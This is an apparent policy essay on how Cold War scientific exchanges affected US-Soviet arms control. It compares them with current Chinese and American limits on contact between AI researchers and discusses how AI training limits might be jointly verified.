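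The earliest period provides little evidence about the effect of contact. Stalin kept inspectors out and Soviet scientists at home, and there were no satellites yet, so freer travel by itself would not have let anyone check a limit on weapons.

Much of the scientific contact between East and West in the 1970s existed because the governments had already decided to get along. According to the National Research Council, Henry Kissinger promoted 11 government agreements on science and technology as a centrepiece of the effort to improve relations with Moscow.

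The early 1980s help to separate the effect of satellites from the effect of leaders' willingness to agree. The satellites kept working, but the governments reached no agreements, so satellites made treaties possible without making leaders want them. Scientific contact also shrank, with academy exchanges falling from 167 person-months a year in each direction, equivalent to about 14 people abroad all year, to 50. But the National Research Council attributes this fall to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the visits, so a simple comparison of contact with treaties would wrongly count it as a political freeze.

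Five periods are too few to settle the question, and leaders changed along with contact in nearly all of them. Individual events in the 1980s are more useful, because participants' accounts and Soviet party files record who proposed and approved what, and when.

### The suspension of 1980

The American government cut contact before the scientists did. After the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the State Department deferred all high-level exchanges and allowed only some working-level ones, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov exile triggers reaction in US physics community*. It also held up a $10 million shipment of American equipment for a joint experiment on generating electricity.

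In January 1980 the Soviet authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov, without trial, to Gorky, a city about 250 miles from Moscow that was closed to foreigners. They accused him of telling Western diplomats and journalists secrets from his work on the hydrogen bomb, but the exile came just after he had publicly criticised the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He had to report to the police every ten days and could not write to foreigners.

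The National Academy of Sciences had made Sakharov a foreign associate in the early 1970s. In February 1980 its council voted 10 to 3 to suspend all joint seminars, symposia, workshops and new projects with the Soviet academy for six months. According to a report on the vote accompanying Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980), some of the three opponents were thought to have wanted a tougher measure, such as a full-year suspension. The first meeting affected was one on lasers at the University of Arizona, which 20 American and 15 Soviet scientists were due to attend in March. The council left individual visits to each scientist's conscience. It later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985.

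### Contact as leverage for human rights

Some American activists wanted scientists to refuse all cooperation until the Soviet government freed imprisoned colleagues and let others emigrate. Moscow valued the exchanges, and American scientists had little else to bargain with. The Harvard Crimson reported that 29 physicists from Harvard and 56 from MIT had telegraphed the president of the Soviet academy, warning that exchanges would seriously deteriorate unless the authorities reversed Sakharov's banishment. The warning would carry weight only if scientists were prepared to act on it. Many also felt that by holding friendly seminars as usual, they would be treating his exile as acceptable.

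Opponents replied that a boycott punished Soviet scientists who had nothing to do with the exile. They also argued that Americans who stayed home could not meet dissidents or see what Soviet laboratories were doing, and that exchanges would be hard to restart once the institutions behind them were gone. The Caltech physicist Kip Thorne continued his ten-year collaboration on gravitational waves with Vladimir Braginsky of Moscow State University. He thought contact between individual scientists was especially important when other channels were breaking down.

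Philip Handler, the academy's president, led the American delegation to a 35-nation scientific forum in Hamburg that February and used the meeting to protest. He argued that a boycott would only spare the Soviet Union international scrutiny of its conduct. The forum's final statement called for respect for human rights but did not mention Sakharov.

The suspension failed in its main aim. Sakharov was still in Gorky when the council restored the programme in 1985. By then, according to the National Research Council, its links with the Soviet academy had weakened so much that it no longer expected effective help with human rights cases. Even after contact resumed, the Soviet academy would intervene only for its own former employees, who made up less than a tenth of the scientists on the lists drawn up in Washington. Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986, after exchanges had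 resumed.

Supporters of the suspension could answer that it may have deterred the Soviet government from treating other scientists the same way, though nobody can test that. A more basic weakness was that the suspension pressured the Soviet academy, which had not ordered the exile and could not end it.

### Private arms talks during the freeze

The council exempted arms control from its suspension. In May 1980, three months after the vote, the American academy set up a 16-member Committee on International Security and Arms Control under Marvin Goldberger, the president of Caltech. American representatives proposed talks to the Soviet academy in Moscow in June and again in the United States in August.

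Contact on arms control survived 1980, one of the worst years of the Cold War. The CPSU Central Committee's top-secret file *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (1980) shows how Moscow handled the proposal. The Soviet academy reported that the Americans hoped to pass recommendations to the governments without much publicity, and that one of their officials saw the talks as a way to restore the meetings the American side had broken off. On 16 December five Central Committee secretaries approved preliminary talks, subject to the usual approval of the delegation's members and instructions. Copies went to the foreign and defence ministers.

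The two groups held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and began regular closed sessions in January 1982. Yevgeny Velikhov, who later advised Gorbachev, chaired the Soviet group. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend against missiles partly with weapons in space. Velikhov then founded a separate committee of Soviet scientists, which began exchanging visits with the Federation of American Scientists that November.

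These contacts had some effect on Soviet thinking about missile defence. Von Hippel, who chaired the Federation, recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013) that the American physicist Richard Garwin taught Soviet colleagues about weaknesses in the American proposals, such as the vulnerability of large laser stations in orbit. In 1984 a group under Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Soviet Space Research Institute, and the military historian Andrei Kokoshin advised Moscow to build cheap countermeasures instead of its own version of SDI. Gorbachev called such defences "sheer fantasy" in September 1985, and over the next two years his government phased out most of its similar programmes. But Velikhov was an expert on high-power lasers and had led a critical review of Soviet laser defences in 1983, so he might have given Gorbachev the same advice without meeting Garwin.

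### Three seismic stations in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests on 30 July 1985, four months after taking power, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration declined, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt. In October, at a Copenhagen conference for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, Velikhov suggested that a private group might verify it.

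The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group with no experience in seismology, accepted the offer. Its physicist Thomas Cochran made a detailed proposal at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, and on 28 May the NRDC and the Soviet academy signed an agreement to jointly run three stations around each country's main test site. The NRDC raised the money privately and recruited university seismologists.

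The Soviet stations stood at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, in a triangle around the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan and 200 to 300 kilometres from it. The Americans began with portable instruments on the surface, starting on 9 July. Workers then drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite for more sensitive seismometers, because the ground is quieter at that depth. Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987), in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, describe what they wanted to measure:

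- the background noise at each frequency
- the speed of seismic waves through the local rock
- how quickly the waves weaken as they travel

The last of these mattered to the dispute over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton cap in the 1974 treaty, as the Reagan administration said. American officials had judged the size of Soviet tests partly by comparison with Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the signal. *The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) reports that an explosion at Semipalatinsk produced waves more than twice as large as an equal explosion in Nevada would have produced at the same distance. If magnitude rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in yield, as in the American formula of 1959, then doubling the waves doubles the estimated yield. A legal 100-kiloton test would be estimated at 200 kilotons,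 which is over the cap.

To test the system, the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons, and the stations recorded them clearly. They concluded that three stations at this distance could detect explosions of about 10 tons, or a hundredth of a kiloton.

Specialists already knew most of this, so the stations mainly persuaded people who did not follow seismology research. Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that both sides already knew about the difference in the rock and had good methods of detection. Soviet censors had been cutting articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals before the journals reached libraries, even articles arguing that there had been no violations.

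### Conditions on both sides

The Soviet military strongly opposed letting foreigners so close to a test site. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) formally approved the project on 9 July, the day the Americans began work, and ordered the party's propaganda department to promote it with an interview in Pravda and a television report from a station. Velikhov told von Hippel that when Gorbachev, after hearing objections in the Politburo, asked him whether the work should go ahead, he replied that the Americans were already there. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* (1997), he said he had obtained permission beforehand from Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. Both accounts could be true if the first permission was informal.

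Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, found in Kremlin documents that the agreement required the scientists to switch off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed, a condition included to satisfy the military. In February 1987, after an American test, the Soviet government prepared to test again. *Soviets to resume N-testing* (Press, 1987) reported that the government ordered the Americans to shut down their equipment for at least three days. The stations could therefore help show that the Soviet Union was not testing, but they had to be off during Soviet tests, when their measurements would have been most useful for settling the dispute over the 150-kiloton cap.

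The American government put its own conditions on the return visit. Three Soviet seismologists were due in November 1986 to choose sites around the Nevada test site. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the administration would let them see the sites only if they also watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, which measures large explosions with a cable buried close to the bomb. The administration wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX for checking compliance with the 1974 treaty. Soviet officials replied that seismologists were the wrong delegation for that purpose.

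The seismologists came to the United States but could not enter Nevada, and chose the sites from material that American colleagues gave them. The American stations opened about a year after the spring 1987 start that Berger and colleagues had expected. The visa condition may have contributed to the delay, although the NRDC said at the time that it could complete the project without the visits. Some officials, however, helped the group get permission to export its instruments and use federal land.

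### A warhead in the Black Sea

By 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating START, a treaty to cut long-range weapons, and disagreed about nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The Soviets wanted to limit them. The Americans, who were ahead in these weapons, said the missiles were too easy to hide for anyone to verify a limit. The two governments had agreed in December 1987 to study the problem together, but Cochran, in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, complained that Washington had done nothing. The US Navy feared that Soviet inspectors would ask to board American ships in return, and its policy was never to say which ships carried nuclear weapons.

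On 5 July 1989 Cochran and four other American physicists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta. The crew had removed every missile except one, which carried a nuclear warhead. The Americans placed a germanium detector, which identifies radioactive materials by the energy of their gamma rays, on the launcher about 70 centimetres from the warhead. They were allowed to record for ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood by to enforce the limit. According to Cochran's *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011), they collected about 24 minutes of data by adding set-up and calibration periods.

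The detector picked up both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Soviet physicists also flew helicopters with neutron detectors past the ship, and Fetter and von Hippel (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, report that these registered the plutonium from up to 76 metres away. However, a detector on a vessel passing alongside could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel. Heavy shielding would probably have prevented all these instruments from detecting the warhead, and a navy could also leave its warheads on shore until a crisis.

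Showing a warhead to foreigners carried some risk. The American team thought its readings revealed no sensitive design information, but Russian weapons laboratories later disagreed. Cochran was told that scientists at Livermore had worked out the warhead's general type by comparing the readings with American designs. He did not think this harmed Soviet security.

### What official policy took from these projects

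The clearest early effect came on 8 August 1986, a month after the first instruments went in, when the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The NRDC credited its project with persuading several moderate members that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. However, House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure just before the Reykjavik summit that October.

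Congress finally forced a pause in American testing in 1992. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) traces this law back to the vote of 1986. But by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia had not tested for two years, so Congress had much stronger reasons to act than in 1986. The June 1990 protocol to the 1974 treaty is more closely connected to the stations. It allowed inspectors at large tests and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country. However, an official experiment in 1988, in which the governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's sites, was a more direct model for the protocol.

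The Black Sea experiment had less effect on agreements. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Cochran in December 1989 that he opposed moving naval warheads ashore, partly because no effective means of verification existed. START contained no verified limit on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles, though the governments promised separately to deploy no more than 880 each. In the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw these weapons from their ships without verification. The experiment had little to do with their decisions.

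Velikhov's tours of Soviet sites probably did the most to correct mistaken beliefs about Soviet weapons. In 1987 he took American congressmen to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States said violated the ABM Treaty. They could see that its location did violate the treaty, but also that it was poorly suited to guiding interceptors. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later began to tear the radar down. Also in 1989, Velikhov showed Americans the lasers at Sary Shagan, which were far too weak to attack satellites, as the Pentagon had suggested they could. Tsypkin was less impressed by such tours, noting that visitors mostly saw equipment whose general characteristics American intelligence had already made public.

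### Which came first

The order of events in 1985 and 1986 suggests that the thaw began with the Soviet leadership. Gorbachev had stopped testing before Velikhov proposed the stations, and he later made the warhead available over the strong objections of Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory. Velikhov could not open a site on his own. When he first proposed showing Americans the Sary Shagan lasers, in February 1987, the Central Committee refused within a week, after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. By 1989 the leadership had changed its mind, although Velikhov had the same American friends as in 1987.

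Yet the contacts that Gorbachev's advisers drew on were older than the thaw. Velikhov had often visited Princeton's fusion laboratory and had been discussing arms control with Americans since 1981, and Sagdeev had met Western scientists at a conference in Geneva in 1958. When Gorbachev wanted to prove that he was not testing, Velikhov already knew Americans he could ask. Without these contacts Gorbachev would probably still have stopped testing, but he would have had more trouble finding Americans willing to check within a year. The academy's decision to exempt arms control in 1980 therefore looks wise, although its talks produced no agreement for the next five years.

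The intermediate-range missile treaty owed less to these contacts. Until early 1987 Gorbachev refused deep cuts unless the United States accepted limits on SDI. That February his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the two issues. Sakharov, newly back from Gorky, was arguing in public that SDI would fail on its own and that Gorbachev should not miss the chance for cuts. Gorbachev soon dropped the condition, and he and Reagan signed the treaty in December. Although Sakharov had needed permission to return to Moscow, he did not have to travel abroad or consult an American to make his case.

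## Limits on contact between American and Chinese AI researchers

Some leading AI researchers at private Chinese companies now need official permission to travel abroad, as Soviet physicists once did, although Chinese citizens in general do not. The American government lets its own AI researchers travel, but it keeps out some Chinese researchers and limits the technology that Americans can share with foreigners. Some of these limits are published rules, while others are drafts or instructions that journalists learned about from anonymous sources.

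| Limit | Country | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States | China | Press reports since 2025; no published text |
| Approval of foreign travel for selected AI staff and some of their families | China | Press reports in 2026; no published text |
| Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | China | In force since 15 September 2026 |
| Registration of certain technology exports | China | In force since 16 October 2026 |
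| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | China | Draft; comments closed on 15 November 2026 |
| Entry ban on graduate students and researchers with ties to military-linked institutions | United States | Presidential proclamation; took effect in June 2020 |
| "Aggressive" revocation of Chinese students' visas | United States | Policy announcement of May 2025 |
| Licences for sharing controlled technology with foreigners | United States | In force; published work is exempt |

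### From advice to permission

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese officials were telling the country's top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), the officials worried that travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had come and that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The Journal noted that Canada had once held a Huawei executive at Washington's request. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met, much as Soviet scientists did.

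GZERO Media (2025) pointed out that the warnings were not a formal ban. They came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and the AI company DeepSeek are based. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February, though he may have had other reasons.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported a stricter system, under which selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. According to the report, which ThePrint carried as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), the government had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, but extending this to private companies was unusual. Officials chose people by how important they seemed to the country, not just by rank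 or employer, so an engineer might need permission when his manager did not. Bloomberg's sources did not know how many people the system would cover.

By late September officials were telling some executives in AI and chip-making that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site summarising Bloomberg's report, said this was not a blanket ban and might not apply to every restricted person's family. The reported aim was to keep technology and expertise from reaching the United States, and controlling relatives' travel could help by making it harder for an executive to emigrate. The KGB had considered Lev Landau's family ties in a similar way.

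These reports rely on anonymous sources, and neither the companies nor the Chinese industry ministry answered Bloomberg's questions in May. But the reports are consistent, and China has since published a regulation that covers some of the same matters.

### The exit regulation

On 31 July 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued new rules on leaving and entering the country, translated into English in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments can stop a citizen from leaving if he has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. It limits exit bans for passport fraud to between six months and three years, but sets no limit on bans for technology offences. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain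 how to appeal, unless telling him could affect national security, which they will often be able to argue in a case about AI.

AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) called the restrictions sweeping. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, concluded that the regulation creates no general requirement to get approval before leaving. The lawyers' description is closer to the text, since Article 4 applies only to people who have broken a rule. The approvals Bloomberg described must therefore have some other basis, presumably unpublished government instructions.

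Chinese officials had already been using exit bans in technology cases. Manus, a company that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In March 2026, according to press reports, the authorities barred its chief executive from leaving China while they investigated. In April the government ordered Manus and Meta to undo the sale. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, thinks Article 4 now provides a clear legal basis for exit bans of this kind.

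### The draft controls on AI technology

Rong (2026), a journalist at the Chinese magazine South Wind Window, thinks the Manus case also helped produce new export controls. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

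China would prohibit the export of some of these altogether. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions models trained on the most sensitive national data and agents that serve defence or core government work. Others would need a licence. Rong explains that a large model would fall into this restricted group if it met any one of these conditions:

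- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It had at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
- It ranked among the ten most capable models in the world.

The draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The new controls would hardly affect DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten, because DeepSeek has published its weights (the values of its parameters) for anyone to download. The exemption would not cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters.

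Even with the exemption, a company would need a licence to release a restricted model openly. The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised automatic approval for such releases, as well as for joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards. But the announcement does not explain how officials would treat the first publication of a restricted method in an academic paper, so a cautious employer might make its researchers wait to publish until someone had asked.

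While the draft is pending, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they sell or license them abroad or transfer control of them to a foreign owner. This requirement covers commercial transactions, so it does not apply to a conversation between researchers at a conference, though the ministry can add further cases by notice.

The spokesperson said that the controls were not aimed at any particular country and would help keep AI under human control. One prohibited technology is AI that writes and alters malicious software on its own, which the ministry feared could reach terrorists or other hostile groups. But Beijing also wants to protect its industry. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposals as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools that matter in its competition with Washington.

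### American visas

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas. It applies to people who have studied at, worked at or received funding from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, its effort to use civilian technology for military purposes. Trump justified it by saying that the Chinese authorities used some students to collect intellectual property. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by September 2020.

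Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. These figures cover many fields besides AI. The American government has not published a list of the institutions, so applicants may not know whether they are affected. Like the McCarran laws, the proclamation judges people by their affiliations, and an ordinary computing degree from one of these institutions can be enough to exclude an applicant.

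In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". That August President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then in the country. A Chinese student choosing where to do a doctorate in machine learning could not have known which statement to believe.

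The Institute of International Education counted about 266,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2024–25, down from 373,000 in 2019–20. The pandemic and better universities in China account for some of the fall. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports an 89 percent drop since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the United States. That figure is a poor measure of limits on contact between the two countries because it includes people from elsewhere and leaves out short visits, which matter more for talks on safety.

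### Export rules and company secrets

As in the 1980s, American export rules can apply to a conversation, for example when an engineer in California explains controlled chip technology to a Chinese colleague. Published information and fundamental research are exempt, so ordinary AI papers and conference talks need no licence.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the number that later appeared in the Chinese draft. The rule exempted open-weight models. In May 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

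The Commerce Department also restricts exports to named organisations. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that had helped host a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety a year earlier. The department said it was acting against groups that developed AI and advanced chips for users close to the Chinese military. Americans can still meet the institute's staff and read its papers, but a university lawyer who is unsure what the rules allow may well advise against a joint project. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported a new protest against such measures from China's commerce ministry in October.

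Companies also limit contact, mostly for commercial reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was waiting up to six months to publish generative AI papers that it considered strategic. In July 2025 the newspaper reported that OpenAI had tightened its vetting of staff and restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects, partly out of concern about foreign spying. An engineer under such rules cannot describe an unreleased model to researchers at other companies, whether in the United States or China.

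### Conferences

Most research in machine learning appears first at a few large annual conferences, and authors usually travel to present it. NeurIPS, one of the largest, met in San Diego in December 2025 and opened a second official site in Mexico City. The organisers said they added it because attendance had grown so much and some past attendees had had trouble getting visas. In 2026, AAAI met in Singapore, ICLR in Rio de Janeiro and ICML in Seoul, so a Chinese author could attend all three of these leading conferences without an American visa. The conferences rotate anyway, and their organisers did not choose these locations mainly to avoid American visas, as the psychologists did when they moved their congress to Montreal in 1954.

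In May 2019 the IEEE, a large American engineering society, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals after the Commerce Department restricted exports to the company. Chinese scientists protested, and the society dropped the ban within days, once the department had clarified the rules.

Something similar happened in March 2026, when new submission rules at NeurIPS appeared to exclude authors from any institution on a wide range of American sanctions lists. This would have included several large Chinese technology companies. Chinese scientific associations called for a boycott. The organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and limited the exclusion to a narrower list. In both cases a private body had gone further than American law required, probably because it feared the penalties for breaking it.

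### The channels that remain

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi set up a new dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The governments scheduled the next exchange for November and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

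*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The quoted passages do not define an incident or mention a role for scientists. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough, but that some experts thought such working groups could keep problems from escalating.

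The closest equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small private meetings that began in England in October 2023, with later meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Its conveners include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people to build weapons of mass destruction. The signers compared this work to scientific cooperation during the Cold War. Chinese participants can attend the meetings held in China without an exit permit or a foreign visa, as Soviet scientists could with the 1967 disarmament talks in Moscow.

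The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on military AI since 2019. In 2023, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and another Western company met discreetly with Chinese experts twice in Geneva, the Financial Times later reported. Company employees can bring knowledge of the newest models to such meetings, but those from Chinese companies are also the people whose travel Beijing now controls most closely.

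Joint research also continues. Wired found that 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7 percent) at NeurIPS in 2025 had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 percent) the year before. There is no sign of a collapse in these figures, but they are based on authors' institutions, so they miss Chinese citizens who work at American universities. The 2025 count also came too early to show much effect from the travel approvals of 2026.

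American researchers can study open-weight Chinese models without meeting their developers. They can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, test how they respond to dangerous requests and publish the results. They cannot do this with models that Chinese companies have not released. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. The October draft was less restrictive and would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps.

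## What limits on AI researchers' contact would cost

If the American and Chinese governments agreed to limit what their companies build, each would want proof that the other was complying. Researchers from both countries would work together to provide some of that proof.

### Three jobs for an AI agreement

One job is to define what the agreement forbids. Suppose it barred companies from releasing any model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Specialists would have to write a test and choose a pass mark. Agreeing on terms also takes work. In 1959 the Geneva delegates lost time because the Russian and English versions of their earlier report seemed to describe different instruments. CISS, a Tsinghua University centre that takes part in an unofficial dialogue with Americans, lists three reports on AI terminology among the results. *Despite trust deficit, US and China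 explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an alert system for AI incidents, which would need a definition of an incident.

Specialists could write most definitions by exchanging drafts. The tests are harder to share, because a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

Another job is to design checks on computing. Many proposals set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors must then account for all computing above it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking whether a country's declarations about its computing are true and whether it is doing anything it has not declared. It describes six largely independent ways to find out. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips,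 taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others use whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Each country could design such checks alone, but it would have little reason to trust a device its rival had designed and wanted to install in its data centres.

The two countries would also have to test the checks together, which takes much more personal contact than writing definitions. American and Soviet scientists did this kind of joint testing in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites that experiment as a case of adversaries developing verification together while they competed over weapons.

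### A joint trial of a limit on training

One possible rule would bar both the United States and China from training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in both China's draft export controls and the American rule of January 2025. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that limit in 29 days. A trial could test the same method of checking with 500 such chips and a limit of 10²³ operations, which they would reach in about six days. In this example, an American team hosts the trial and a Chinese team does the checking, and they later swap roles.

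The teams first write down the rule, including whether two shorter runs on the same model count as one long one. They then build power meters and network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Each team takes apart some of the finished devices to look for anything not in the agreed design. The Chinese engineers visit the cluster, count the chips and check that no cable bypasses a tap.

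During the run, the host periodically saves snapshots of the model's weights and records the data used between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this technique but finds that most such methods still need research. The host also hands over a cryptographic commitment to each snapshot, a short string that reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change to them.

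Afterwards the checkers pick some intervals at random and repeat the training for those intervals on a separate "trusted cluster", to see whether they get nearly the same weights. Baker and colleagues explain how two parties who distrust each other could share such a cluster. The checkers supply and guard the chips so that the host cannot rig the result. To stop the checkers from taking the model home, the host controls the building's communications and searches people as they leave.

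Sampling works here as it does in tax audits. If the host faked 2 percent of the intervals and the checkers repeated 100 intervals, they would have an 87 percent chance of hitting at least one fake. However, a host might fabricate snapshots that pass the test, and the checkers can't detect undeclared work by repeating what was declared.

The checkers look for undeclared work by comparing the electricity the chips used with what the declared training should have needed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the limits of this method on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116 percent of the machines' declared capacity. A host who arranged the hidden work to keep the energy total matching could conceal at least 41 percent. The figure fell to 5.9 percent when the checkers could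 also repeat the declared work under the observed conditions and the strictest other restrictions applied.

The 100,000-chip data centre could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Forty-one percent of that is enough for five hidden runs at the limit, while 5.9 percent is not enough for one. A check might therefore catch serious cheating if the host cooperates, but would miss it otherwise.

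| Step | What a team reveals | Must people meet? | Limits that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | How it counts operations and separates one run from another | No | Company secrecy |
| Build the instruments | Which signs of cheating it can detect | Yes, to take devices apart | Exit approvals, visas |
| Inspect the cluster | Number and type of chips, wiring, security systems | Yes, with the host's escorts | Exit approvals, visas, export rules on chip technology |
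| Train the model | Power use, samples of network traffic, commitments | No, once the instruments are in place | Draft Chinese controls on computing clusters, if China hosts |
| Repeat parts of the training | Code, data and snapshots, but only inside the trusted cluster | Yes, to guard the chips and the exits | Export controls on the checkers' own chips |
| Try to cheat | Ways to defeat the checks | For tampering with hardware | Military or intelligence secrecy |

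The teams could train a published model on public text, so the trial would not have to expose any company's best work. The attempts at cheating would be more sensitive, because a team that found a good way to hide computing might prefer to keep it secret, as the American government did with the theory of decoupled explosions in 1959.

The people who need to meet are chip and network engineers, staff who write training code, and security specialists skilled at breaking systems. There are very few of them. IFP, an American think tank, estimated in 2026 that barely 50 people in the world worked on technical AI verification, and called even that count optimistic. Refusing a visa or exit approval to two or three of them could end a project.

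Holding the trial in Singapore would avoid the American visa rules, but engineers at Chinese companies would still need approval to leave China, and American engineers would still need licences to explain controlled technology. A government that wanted the trial could exempt the participants from its own rules. The limits would therefore most harm private trials held before either government had decided it wanted an agreement. The seismic stations of 1986 began as a private project of that sort.

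Engineers are already testing verification tools without a rival state's participation. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article from the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system for repeating computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. IFP concedes that foreign governments may distrust technology developed under American leadership, but considers speed more important than involving them from the start. That choice is reasonable if Chinese engineers can examine the designs later. Otherwise, the United States may develop good tools that China refuses to install.

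### How much a conversation can give away

Officials have a better case for restricting AI researchers than they had for restricting seismologists. A paper on telling earthquakes from explosions did not help anyone build a bomb. AI methods are useful to both companies and armed forces, and some can be explained in a sentence. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which significantly improved performance on many tasks. Testers use such techniques to find out the most a model can do, so two teams comparing their tests could easily teach each other how to get better performance from their models.

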